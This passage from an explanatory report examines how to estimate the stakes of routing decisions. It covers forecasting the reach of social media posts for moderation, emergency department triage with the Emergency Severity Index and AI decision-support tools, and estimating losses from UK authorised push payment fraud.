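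A queue that ranks posts by views multiplied by severity needs fairly accurate view forecasts, even though it only uses the order of the results. A severity-10 post that will get 3,000 views scores 30,000, so it should rank above a severity-1 post that will get 20,000 views. If the model forecasts 1,500 views for the severe post and 20,000 for the mild one, the severe post scores only 15,000 and ranks below the mild one.

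The rule depends on the average harm, but a model trained on the logarithm of views tends to forecast something closer to the typical outcome. The average is higher because a few posts reach very large audiences. Suppose a post's views equal the forecast multiplied by a random factor, and the logarithm of that factor follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The average outcome is then about 1.65 times the forecast. A platform that doesn't correct for this will send too few posts to review, and checking whether the forecasts rank posts in the right order won't reveal the error.

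Statisticians call quantities like these heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large cases make up much of the total. Among ordinary users' photos with at least ten reshares, Cheng and colleagues found that the number of reshares followed a power law with an exponent of 2.2. If the distribution followed this power law exactly, photos with at least 1,000 reshares would be about 16 times as rare as photos with at least 100, and the top 1% of photos would receive about 46% of all the reshares.

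A forecaster can be right about most posts and still miss much of the harm. Fewer than 3% of the tweets that Martin and colleagues studied had ten or more retweets. A forecaster who always predicted "fewer than ten" would be right more than 97% of the time but would miss every tweet that spread further.

### How much anyone can know in advance

Some researchers suspect that better models can't solve this, because chance decides much of what becomes popular. The classic evidence is a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in an artificial cultural market. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, the same content reached very different levels of popularity in independent settings. If quality decided success, the same content should have done about equally well in each.

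Cheng and colleagues looked for the same effect on Facebook, where different people often upload identical photos. They found 983 groups of identical photos, with 38,073 uploads. In a typical group, one upload or a few got most of the reshares and the rest got hardly any. That supports Salganik, Dodds and Watts, but the most-shared uploads were also partly predictable. Given the early reshares of ten uploads of a photo, the researchers' model picked the one that would spread furthest in 49.7% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing.

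Martin and colleagues were more pessimistic. To find out whether their best R² of 0.48 reflected weak models or real randomness, they simulated a network of 7 million accounts in which each account that shared a post had a fixed chance of passing it on to each follower. They then ran 8 billion cascades (chains of shares that start from one post) and calculated how well a forecaster with perfect knowledge could do.

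When every post was equally contagious, the best possible R² was about 0.93. When contagiousness differed by only 15% from post to post, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew exactly how contagious each post was. This is probably because more contagious posts have larger and more variable audiences. Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also lowered R² substantially. In one setting, increasing the error in estimated contagiousness from 20% to 30% cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

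The simulation leaves out a great deal, as Martin and colleagues acknowledge. It ignores people's limited attention and the way friends cluster, so the exact limits on prediction could be different on a real platform. R² is also sensitive to a few extreme cases, so a model could rank posts well and still have a low R².

Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from what information each lets the forecaster use. Martin and colleagues count only forecasts made before a post goes out, because they want to know what makes things succeed. They call extrapolating from the first shares "peeking". A content moderator has no reason to avoid peeking, because the platform only needs to know whether a post will spread, and the evidence can be the author's record or 300 shares in the first ten minutes. However, people see the post while the moderator waits for those shares.

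Peeking at early reshares also has limits, and it helps least in distinguishing among posts that spread widely, where moderation most needs help. In the Facebook data, Cheng and colleagues found that half the photos that reached any given number of reshares went on to double it. Predicting whether a photo would double was easier at 25 reshares than at five. But among photos that all became large, early reshares were much less useful for predicting which would become the largest. Telling apart photos with 1,000 to 2,000 reshares was much harder than telling apart photos with 100 to 200.

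Forecasts can still be useful for routing. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues in which the model explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets (R² of 0.34). When the researchers grouped tweets by forecast, however, the average forecast and the average outcome agreed almost perfectly (0.98). The rule p × s > t needs that kind of average, so it can make the best choices that the information allows. It will still send some posts that later reach millions of people down the fast path, because nothing distinguished them at the time.

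### Newer predictors

The most recent data behind these results are from 2020, before large language models came into wide use. Newer methods can use the text, the pictures and the pattern of replies together, so it seems reasonable to expect them to do much better.

Language models haven't met that expectation on their own. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) introduces a shared test for popularity forecasts and a model that combines a post's content, its timing and the structure of its replies. Combining them improved forecasts, while language models "remain limited in predicting social popularity". That fits the older finding that content is a weak guide to how far a post will spread. A language model may interpret a post correctly but still lack the information to predict whether anyone with a large following will see it.

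*AutoCas* (2025) adapts a language model to forecast how many users will have taken part in a post's spread by a much later time. Like earlier methods that peek, it needs a record of the early spread, including who shared the post with whom and when. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026) applies a general-purpose model pretrained on tables of data to the same task.

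The heavy tail also makes these systems harder to build. *MVP* (2025), which describes the winning entry in the video track of a 2025 popularity-forecasting contest, lists the highly skewed distribution of video popularity among the factors that complicate training and testing. The training data contain thousands of ordinary videos for every huge one, so a model has few examples of the cases that matter most for review.

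Researchers have had more success predicting engagement, meaning how viewers respond to a video, for instance what share of it they watch. *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) cites work on 5.3 million YouTube videos in which this kind of measure was stable over time and a model could predict it accurately before upload. But a video that holds every viewer's attention may still have only 50 viewers, and the harm from a rule-breaking post also depends on how many people see it.

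### The platform's own part in reach

Haimovich and colleagues list feed ranking, the software that chooses what each user sees, among the causes of a post's views, alongside users' interests and resharing. So when Meta forecasts how far a post will spread, it is partly forecasting what its own recommender will do.

Szabo and Huberman studied Digg, a site where users voted for news stories and an algorithm moved some of them to the front page. Only 7.1% of submitted stories got there, but they received 72% of all votes. A story that reached the front page at noon got about 400 votes in its first two hours, compared with about 200 for one that got there at midnight. About 11% of the promoted stories faded much faster than the rest. The researchers guessed that the algorithm had misjudged the appeal of these stories, which would mean they got their early votes because Digg had put them in front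 of people.

This gives a platform an advantage over outside researchers. It knows which posts its recommender is about to push and can use that in its forecast. It can also change the outcome, for example by holding back a post while a reviewer looks at it.

Because these forecasts depend on the platform's recommender, they can suddenly become inaccurate when it changes. A model trained on last year's posts has learned how posts spread under last year's recommender. If engineers then change the feed to show more videos from strangers, a post from an account with 40 followers may reach far more people than any similar post in the training data, and the forecast will be too low. A platform that uses predicted reach to decide which posts a human reviews therefore needs to compare forecasts with actual views again after each major change to its feed, and to check small accounts separately.

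## Estimating how urgently a patient needs care

An emergency department nurse has only a few minutes with an arriving patient to forecast the rest of the visit, whereas a platform can update its forecast of a post's reach with every new view. In a process called triage, the nurse uses this forecast to rank patients by acuity, meaning how urgently they need care. Almost everyone who waits eventually sees a clinician, so the ranking mostly determines how soon, but the delay itself harms patients with a stroke or septic shock.

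In most American hospitals, a nurse estimates the stakes by applying a written rule. Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, developed the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) in 1998. It sorts patients into five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The Emergency Nurses Association, which has owned the ESI since 2019, says 94% of US emergency departments use it.

### The four decision points

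The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions, which the nurse answers in order.

- **A. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now?** If so, the patient is level 1. Inserting a breathing tube or giving blood counts as an intervention. A brain scan for a suspected stroke doesn't, because it is a diagnostic test.
- **B. Is this a high-risk situation?** Level 2 is for patients who are likely to deteriorate, are newly confused, or are in severe pain or distress. Examples include chest pain that suggests a heart attack and a fever during chemotherapy. The nurse considers level 2 for anyone who rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or more, but a patient with a painful broken bone can wait if nerves and blood flow are intact.
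- **C. How many kinds of resources will the patient need?** Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
- **D. Are the vital signs dangerous?** For an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92% tells the nurse to reconsider the level.

At point D, the nurse reconsiders the patient's level but doesn't have to change it. In one of the handbook's cases, a 28-year-old with abdominal pain had her last period eight weeks ago. Her heart rate of 120 and low blood pressure move her from level 3 to level 2, because she may be bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. A 34-year-old with abdominal pain, vomiting and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3.

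### Danger at the top, workload at the bottom

The first two levels describe how much danger the patient is in, and the other three describe how much work the patient will make for the department, with point D as a safeguard. The nurse counts kinds of resources, so a blood count and an electrolyte test count as one because both are lab tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Intravenous drugs count as a resource, but tablets and crutches don't.

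According to the handbook, stable patients still need sorting, and the number of resources each one needs helps staff send them to the right area. Many hospitals treat patients at levels 4 and 5 in a separate "fast track" for simple cases. These patients still see a clinician, unlike cases on the fast path.

The workload count is an odd measure of priority. If two patients would suffer equally from waiting, seeing the quicker one first shortens the total wait, but ESI ranks the patient who needs more work higher. This makes sense only to the extent that sicker patients need more tests. A separate fast track avoids some of the extra waiting by giving quick cases their own queue.

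The resource count can also vary between departments when the danger to the patient is the same. The handbook puts a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat at level 4 if the department routinely takes throat cultures, and at level 5 if it doesn't. Elsewhere it says that a patient should need the same resources in any emergency department.

The mixture matters most at level 3. Someone whose heart attack causes only tiredness and nausea needs two resources, an electrocardiogram and blood tests. Someone with a stomach bug who needs blood tests and a drip also uses two. If the nurse misses the danger at point B and the vital signs look normal, both patients end up at level 3. The handbook cites research in which nurses were accurate at point B only about 43% of the time.

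The Australian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales specify how soon a doctor should see a patient at each level, but the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) leaves that to the hospital.

### What the fifth edition changed

The association released the current version, the fifth, in March 2023. The algorithm is "fundamentally unchanged", according to the handbook's preface, but the association removed two questions from point B. Nurses had been choosing levels according to how many beds were free, and the association wanted them to consider only the patient's condition. A level 2 patient stays at level 2 even if they have to wait because the department is crowded.

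A stakes estimator should not lower its estimate because the queue is long, since the estimate would then no longer show how much harm the queue is doing. The handbook describes colleagues pressing triage nurses to downgrade patients because of crowding, so rewording the question may not end the practice.

The fifth edition also puts more weight on abnormal vital signs in patients who first seem less urgent. It adds material on how racism and other biases distort triage and drops fourth-edition practice cases that reinforced bias. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Revisions focus on enhanced use of algorithm to avoid misinterpretations* (2023) announced a new course exam with many patient cases.

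Better guidance can reduce errors, but the gain may not last. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) studied 281,268 injured patients from before and after a trauma system revised its rules for triaging injured people before they reach hospital. Undertriage, which means ranking patients as less urgent than they are, fell by 15.2% immediately and then rose by 2.4% a year for five years. If both figures are relative changes, about 70% of the gain was lost by the end of the five years.

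### Five million visits in California

The largest test of ESI is *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020. A 2024 correction, *Clarification of Version Index Used in Study*, made explicit that the study covers the fourth version.

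The team needed a way to tell from the records whether a nurse had chosen the right level. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on lists of treatments and events that indicate serious illness. The most serious were critical events within an hour of arrival, such as mechanical ventilation, admission to intensive care or death. Other critical events included the same ones occurring later and the use of certain emergency drugs. The team combined these lists with the resources each patient used.

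| Level the nurse chose | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two resources and no critical event |
| 2 | a first-hour critical event | fewer than two resources |
| 3 | any critical event | fewer than two resources |
| 4 | two or more resources, hospital admission or any listed treatment | no resources |
| 5 | any resource, hospital admission or any listed treatment | (not possible) |

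Reviewers who didn't know the algorithm's verdicts then checked 200 records and agreed with it in 96% of them.

Nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They overtriaged patients, ranking them as more urgent than they were, in 28.9% of visits and undertriaged them in 3.3%. The researchers judged about a third of the undertriage and a quarter of the overtriage to be clinically meaningful. The other errors included cases such as a level 4 patient who turned out to need two kinds of test.

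The undertriage rate was low, at 3.3%, mainly because few patients are critically ill. ESI's sensitivity, the share of critically ill patients whom nurses placed in level 1 or 2, was only 65.9%. The critically ill patients whom nurses placed in lower-priority levels included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients at level 3 with septic shock who needed a breathing tube.

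The published figures imply that about 3% of all visits involved a critical event. A rule that put every patient at level 3 would therefore have had an undertriage rate of about 3%, slightly lower than the nurses' rate, without identifying any critically ill patients. A hospital that tracks only undertriage per visit can't tell whether its nurses are doing better than that rule at identifying these patients.

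The sensitivity figure also needs careful interpretation. Nurses did much better with the most urgent cases. Of patients with a first-hour critical event, 14.1% were in levels 3 to 5, and another 46.8% were in level 2 when they should have been in level 1. Many of the other misses were less dramatic. Among level 3 patients who later needed an emergency drug from the second tier of the team's list, about half got concentrated sugar solution for low blood sugar. Some of these patients may have been well on arrival and become ill while they waited. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't fully separate patients who were ranked wrongly from those who declined unexpectedly.

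The overtriage figure depends even more on hindsight. If a nurse puts a patient with chest pain at level 2 and the patient turns out to need only one kind of test, the study counts this as overtriage, even though the nurse followed the handbook. The definitions also depend on treatment, so a patient whose serious illness nobody noticed could count as correctly ranked.

#### Which patients nurses misjudged

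Sax and colleagues compared groups of patients after adjusting for vital signs, hospital and other factors. In the table, 1.18 means a group's risk was 18% higher than the comparison group's.

| Patients | Compared with | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| Women | Men | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Aged 80 or over | Aged 18 to 29 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Taking insulin or a sulfonylurea (both lower blood sugar) | Not taking them | 1.30 | 0.90 |
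| Many chronic illnesses | Few | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| Arrived by ambulance | Arrived another way | 1.09 | 0.68 |

Nurses ranked patients with many chronic illnesses too low more often than other patients, and too high less often, so the levels they assigned this group tended to be too low. A hospital could correct some of this with information it already has. Sax and colleagues suggest alerting the triage nurse when a patient uses insulin or was recently in intensive care.

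Nurses undertriaged and overtriaged Black patients more often. Raising the urgency level of every Black patient would reduce undertriage but increase overtriage, so a flag wouldn't fix the problem. The gap was wider when race and sex were combined, with Black men having a 41% higher risk of undertriage than White women.

Where a patient went also mattered. Undertriage was three times as common at the worst hospital as at the best, and overtriage 2.5 times.

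### A different answer from Brazil

Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, compared nurses' ESI levels with doctors' for 96,071 adult visits to a large hospital in Porto Alegre between 2013 and 2015. Unusually, the treating doctor there entered a second level at the end of every visit, knowing what had happened to the patient. The team grouped the levels into high (1 and 2), moderate (3) and low (4 and 5), because a move between levels 4 and 5 hardly affects a patient's care.

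| | California | Porto Alegre |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the right level | Treatments and resources on record | Doctor's level at the end of the visit |
| Categories compared | Five levels | Three groups |
| Ranked too low | 3.3% of visits | about 9% |
| Ranked too high | 28.9% of visits | about 8% |
| Effect of old age on undertriage | Less common | More common |

The error rate in Porto Alegre was 17%, about half the Californian figure, but a much larger share of the errors left patients waiting too long. Much of the difference probably comes from the standards used to judge errors. Three groups leave less room for error than five levels, and a doctor looking back is unlikely to call a patient overtriaged just because one test was enough. The doctors presumably knew the nurse's level, since it guided the patient's care, and may have been reluctant to contradict it. Sax and colleagues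 report that earlier studies found error rates from 12% to 45%, depending on the definition.

The patients whom the Brazilian nurses ranked too low were more likely to be admitted to hospital and to have critical outcomes than others at the same level, so the doctors' corrections seem to have identified patients in real danger. Level 3 patients with a heart rate of 130 or more had roughly twice the odds of belonging at a more urgent level. The nurses already had formal ESI training, had passed an exam and took refresher courses every year, so more training alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

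The two studies' findings differ most for older patients. In California, patients aged 80 and over were a third less likely to be undertriaged than young adults. In Porto Alegre, patients aged 70 and over had 1.5 times the odds of undertriage at level 3, and 2.2 times the odds at levels 4 and 5.

*Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) covers 418,025 stays at one American academic hospital, with death in hospital or admission to intensive care within 24 hours as the outcome. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) describes short-term death and intensive care admission as the usual standards for judging triage systems.

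Patients aged 80 and over had 1.96 times the risk of adults under 65 at the same ESI levels. ESI also ranked the older patients less well, with a C statistic of 0.754, compared with 0.818 for adults under 65. The C statistic is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome as more urgent than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half.

So level 3 patients aged 85 and 30 face different risks, and a hospital that sends both to the same queue treats those risks as equal. This fits the Brazilian result better than the Californian one, because Sax and colleagues counted the treatments patients received, including drugs for low blood sugar, and a frail patient can die without receiving aggressive treatment.

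### What machine-learned triage predicts

A machine-learning system can predict a patient's risk directly. Sax and colleagues cite a study by Levin and others in which an electronic triage system distinguished among mid-level patients better than the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) and identified more of those who needed admission.

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe a tool that three emergency departments in one US health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. Its models, trained separately for each site, estimate the probability of three outcomes:

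- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department
- admission to hospital

The tool takes the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, five vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. It recommends level 1 or 2 when the probability of critical care or surgery passes a threshold, and uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3, 4 and 5. It shows the nurse its recommendation within seconds, with reasons in plain language.

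Admission is a closer measure of illness than the number of tests, but it is still a proxy. Emergency physicians can differ twofold in how readily they admit patients, according to Sax and colleagues, and a model trained on admissions learns those habits. If doctors at a hospital tended to send some group of sick patients home, the model will rate similar patients as less urgent. The health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a similar flaw.

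#### Results in working hospitals

The researchers compared the 180 days before and after the tool's introduction at the three departments. The share of patients whom nurses put in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 minutes of the drop to the tool.

The study apparently found that triage identified a larger share of critically ill patients even as it moved patients down the scale. According to iatroX, a medical software vendor summarizing the original trial report, triage identified 78.8% of critical care patients before the tool was introduced and 83.1% after. The share of all patients in levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9% over the same period. If the tool caused both changes, triage got better at telling patients apart and didn't simply become more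 cautious.

The study can't rule out other causes because it had no comparison group and began during the pandemic, when the mix of patients was changing. Visits rose by 9.6%, and if the extra patients had milder complaints, the share in levels 4 and 5 would have risen anyway. Several of the 2026 paper's authors work for Danaher or Radiometer, which make medical diagnostics.

That paper mainly reports financial results. Hospital revenue rose by $15.4 million, and the estimated gain in operating margin was $12.6 million or $0.9 million, depending on how the hospital counts its fixed costs. Both gains come from treating more patients with the same staff. A hospital that judged the tool by its finances would learn a lot about overtriage but very little about delays in urgent care, such as a sepsis patient waiting three hours.

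Other evidence on patient outcomes is thin. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found six studies published between 2020 and 2025, with 146 to 22,272 patients each. The studies were observational studies, cross-sectional evaluations and trials of systems under development.

A randomised trial would be much stronger evidence, and *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports one from a high-volume emergency department. The trial assigned 18,000 adults in equal numbers to triage with an AI-supported system, the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) or the Manchester scale. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI system than with the Manchester scale (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

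That result is hard to believe. With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval that narrow would require roughly 370 deaths in the Manchester group, or about 6% of patients. In Porto Alegre, 1.3% of emergency patients died at any point in their hospital stay. Either the department treated exceptionally sick people or something is wrong with the figures. The trial shouldn't carry much weight until another team repeats it.

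#### Choosing which errors to make

Under ESI, the balance between undertriage and overtriage depends on the decisions of thousands of nurses. A hospital that uses a model can set the balance deliberately by choosing the model's threshold. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* shows how much this matters in a related task, identifying severely injured patients before they reach hospital. The study applied a Swedish model to Norwegian trauma records.

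| | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| Actual triage | 56.0% | 30.6% |
| Model set to limit undertriage | 5.0% | 61.0% |
| Model set to limit overtriage | 16.8% | 35.0% |

The second setting removes most of the undertriage and slightly increases overtriage. The first removes most of the remaining undertriage but nearly doubles overtriage. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed severe injury does compared with calling out a trauma team unnecessarily, and on how many trauma teams there are. These results come from past records, so nobody knows how closely ambulance crews would follow the model.

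### When the nurse and the model disagree

Nurses in the three departments could reject the tool's recommendation, so the results reflect nurses and software working together, not the model alone. Nurses must have followed the tool fairly often. If the mix of patients had stayed the same, an 11.5-point rise in levels 4 and 5 would mean that at least one patient in nine got a different level than they would have before.

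A nurse who overrides the tool can correct its errors or add new ones. In an invented example, 1,000 critically ill patients arrive. The nurse and the tool would both put 700 of them in level 1 or 2. Only the tool would catch another 130, only the nurse would catch another 90, and both would miss the remaining 80.

| When they disagree, the nurse | Critically ill patients missed |
|---|---|
| always follows the tool | 170 |
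| always keeps their own level | 210 |
| follows the tool half the time, at random | 190 |
| always takes the more urgent level | 80 |

Letting nurses override the tool freely works better than the tool alone only if they can tell which disagreements they are right about, so that they catch more of the 90 patients the tool would miss than they miss of the 130 it would catch. Always using the more urgent of the two ratings misses the fewest patients in danger. But it also raises every patient whom either the nurse or the tool wrongly thinks is in danger, so the top two levels fill up and the patients in them wait longer.

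Nurses' judgement may add little to a model's predictions on average. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York compared a model trained on more than a million past visits with the forecasts of more than 500 nurses, over nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. Adding the nurses' forecasts to the model's didn't significantly improve its accuracy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. But the nurses and the model were predicting hospital admission, which is much more common than critical illness. A nurse who notices that one patient looks grey and sweaty could save that patient's life with little effect on average accuracy.

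Whether nurses override the tool toward more or less urgent levels probably depends on who is on shift. The ESI handbook cites research in which experienced nurses tended to undertriage and less experienced ones to overtriage. Crowding could also push overrides toward less urgent levels, since a nurse under pressure to free up beds can reject a level 2 recommendation as easily as they could choose level 3 without the tool. A hospital can check for this by recording both the tool's level and the nurse's, then comparing outcomes for patients whom nurses moved to a less urgent level with outcomes for those they kept at the tool's level.

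## Estimating how much money will be lost

Predicting the stakes seems easier for a bank than for a triage nurse, because the amount of a payment is on record before anyone decides whether to check it. But if the primary model lets a fraudulent £200 transfer through, the final loss can be less than £200 if the bank recovers some of the money, or much more if the customer sends more money to the same criminal. It also matters whether the customer or the bank ends up paying.

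British data show how far the amount of a payment and the resulting loss can differ. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account, for example to rent a holiday home that doesn't exist. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts gross losses from APP fraud in 2025 at £576.4 million, which includes money that banks later recovered.

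### Recovered money and refunds

Victims got back £354.3 million of that total, or 61%. The figure combines refunds from the victim's own bank with money taken back from the account that received it. Only the money taken back reduces the overall loss, because a refund just moves the loss from the customer to the bank. UK Finance doesn't publish the split, so a bank can't use these figures to estimate how much of a typical fraudulent payment it will recover.

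The share of their money that victims get back depends on the type of scam. They got back 80% when the criminal posed as the police or their bank, and 20% when the criminal posed as the head of their company.

Liability explains part of the variation. Refunds to many victims have been mandatory since 7 October 2024, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025). The rules cover payments of up to £85,000 that individuals, very small businesses and charities send to UK accounts, if the victim claims within 13 months. The consumer group Which? (2026) notes that the scheme excludes international transfers and transfers within the same bank.

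Suppose a customer is about to send £5,000 to a fraudster. The customer's bank will probably have to refund the money if it goes to another British bank, but the rules don't require a refund if it goes abroad. An estimator that counts only the bank's own losses will predict almost no loss on the foreign payment, even though the customer could lose all £5,000. Choosing whether to predict the bank's losses or the customer's is like choosing whether to predict an insurer's health costs or a patient's illness. The choice matters more now because victims of APP fraud sent £69.6 million abroad in 2025, 40% more than in 2024.

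UK Finance says banks reimbursed 88% of the losses covered by the rules in the first year. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) says it can't yet exclude ineligible claims from its own calculation, so the actual rate could be higher than its figures.

### A small payment that starts a scam

Later payments can matter much more than refunds. Suppose a customer transfers £200 to someone they have never paid before. The primary model lets the transfer through but gives it a 5% chance of being fraud. If it is fraud, there is a 30% chance the customer will send the criminal another £30,000 over the following weeks. Having a person review the transfer costs the bank £15.

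| | Counting the amount | Counting the whole case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the transfer is a fraud | £200 | £200 + 30% × £30,000 = £9,200 |
| Expected loss, at a 5% chance of fraud | £10 | £460 |
| Route, with a £15 review | fast path | review |

The two estimates lead to different routing decisions for the transfer, even though the fraud probability is the same. If the loss estimate counts only the amount, the transfer would need a fraud probability above 7.5% to get a review. If it counts the whole case, the threshold would be 0.16%, so a reviewer would see the transfer even if the primary model were 99% sure that it was genuine.

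The 30% doesn't have to be accurate, because the expected loss is above £15 whenever the chance of further transfers is above one in 300. An estimator could make that chance almost 90 times too low and still send the transfer to a reviewer, as long as it doesn't treat the chance as zero.

The £460 is the expected loss, which is more than a review would save on average, because some customers will ignore the reviewer's advice and the bank may catch some of the later payments anyway. Suppose the bank would stop 80% of the later money without reviewing the first transfer. The first review then protects 5% × (£200 + 30% × £6,000), or £100. If only one customer in four listens to the reviewer, the review saves £25 on average, which is still more than it costs.

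These discounts could be too large or too small. UK Finance says investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the fraud harder to detect as the amounts grow. A customer who trusts the payee is also likely to go ahead despite warnings. The bank may therefore be less likely to catch the £30,000, or to talk the customer out of sending it, than its success with other payments suggests.

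### How common such sequences are

UK Finance reports cases, payments and losses for eight types of APP scam. The averages below are calculated from its 2025 totals.

| Scam | Cases | Payments per case | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | 175,809 | 1.5 | £670 |
| Advance fee (a fee or deposit to release a prize or goods) | 24,080 | 3.5 | £2,430 |
| Impersonation of other organisations | 18,435 | 1.7 | £2,000 |
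| Investment | 14,893 | 3.8 | £14,870 |
| Romance | 6,335 | 9.7 | £6,190 |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | 6,016 | 3.2 | £9,230 |
| Invoice (a genuine bill with false account details) | 2,305 | 1.6 | £17,920 |
| Impersonation of the victim's boss | 197 | 1.3 | £28,000 |
| All | 248,070 | 2.1 | £2,320 |

Victims made 519,433 payments in 248,070 cases. Each case has at least one payment, so the other 271,363 payments (52%) were second or later payments. This share slightly understates how common repeat payments are, because UK Finance counts a victim who pays from two accounts as two cases.

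Most cases are still small. Purchase scams make up 71% of the total and average 1.5 payments, so many must be a single transfer. The four types that average more than three payments (investment, romance, advance fee and police or bank impersonation) account for only 21% of cases but 65% of the money lost. An estimator that uses the payment amount will therefore be roughly right for most frauds but wrong for the ones that cost the most.

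The £200 example assumes an average loss of £9,200 for a fraud of that kind. This is close to the average for police and bank impersonation and well below the average for investment scams, but almost 14 times the average for purchase scams, the most common kind. The assumed loss is therefore plausible for some scams but far too high for purchase scams. UK Finance doesn't publish the order or size of the payments within a case, so we can't tell from its data how often a £200 payment leads to a £30,000 loss. It does say romance scammers usually ask for smaller amounts at first.

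To forecast the loss, a bank needs some idea of which type of scam a payment might be part of. A £200 payment to a stranger selling a phone will probably cost the customer about £200 if it is a fraud. The same payment to an unfamiliar investment firm could be the first of many. The bank can learn the difference from its own records, since it already has to link payments to cases to report scam figures.

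Payment sequences are also getting longer. The average case grew from 1.6 payments in 2020 to 2.1 in 2025, and the average romance scam grew from 5.7 to 9.7. An estimator trained on cases from 2020 would miss much of the loss that now follows a first payment.

### Models in two parts

Most payments lose nothing, which makes it hard to train a single model to predict losses. In a public set of card payments that researchers often use, only 492 of 284,807 were frauds. Modellers usually split the problem in two:

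**expected loss = probability that a loss occurs × average size of the loss if one occurs**

One model learns from all payments to predict whether a loss will occur, and another learns from the frauds alone to predict how large the loss will be. Using two models lets each rely on different clues. A payment to a new payee may be a sign of fraud, while the customer's savings balance is a better guide to how much a criminal could take.

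In the routing rule p × s > t, the probability part is p and the size part is s. A bank that already has a fraud probability from its primary model needs only the size model to route by stakes. Using the expected loss as s would count p twice. If the £200 transfer had a 4% chance of fraud, the expected loss would be £368. Multiplying by 4% again would give just under £15, which would send the transfer down the fast path.

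Multiplying the predicted chance of fraud by the predicted loss works only if the size model predicts the average loss among frauds. Suppose a bank's models can't tell two kinds of £200 payment apart. Half go to online sellers, and each has a 9% chance of being fraudulent and loses £200 if it is. The other half go to investment firms, and each has a 1% chance of being fraudulent and loses £30,000 if it is. The overall fraud rate is 5%, and the average expected loss is £159. Nine in ten frauds involve online sellers, so the average loss among frauds is £3,180, and 5% of that is £159. If the modellers weight the two losses equally because half the payments are of each kind, they get an average loss of £15,100 and an expected loss of £755.

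*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* studies the more general problem of making a decision that depends on a combination of several predicted quantities. It constructs cases where predicting the quantities first and then deciding is optimal, and others where this is arbitrarily worse than training a model on the final decision.

#### Why logarithms understate the average

Losses are heavy-tailed, so modellers often train the size model on the logarithm of each loss to keep a few huge losses from dominating the training. As with the forecasts of views, its predictions are then closer to the typical loss than to the average.

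Suppose three otherwise identical frauds cost £100, £1,000 and £10,000. Their base-10 logarithms are 2, 3 and 4. The average logarithm is 3, which converts back to £1,000, but the average loss is £3,700. The converted figure is the geometric mean, which is never larger than the ordinary average and equals it only when all the losses are the same.

At a 1% chance of fraud, the expected loss is £10 using the converted forecast and £37 using the true average. If a human review costs £15, this error causes the payment to skip review.

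The gap grows quickly as losses become more varied. The factor is e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation. It is 1.65 when σ is 1, as in the forecasts of views, and about 7.4 when σ is 2.

A common correction, called smearing, multiplies new forecasts by the average ratio of past losses to their forecasts. In the example, the model forecast £1,000 for all three frauds, and the actual losses were 0.1, 1 and 10 times that amount, so the bank multiplies new forecasts by 3.7. The bank could instead train the model to predict the average loss directly, without taking the logarithm of each loss.

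Both corrections depend heavily on the largest cases. Without the £10,000 fraud, the smearing factor would be 0.55, and the correction would lower the forecasts. One factor for all payments will also be wrong if some scams have more varied losses than others. Investment scams probably need a larger factor than purchase scams, but splitting the data by type leaves fewer frauds for estimating each factor.

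### The same calculation in lending

Lenders have long used a version of this formula to estimate what a loan will cost them:

**expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure**

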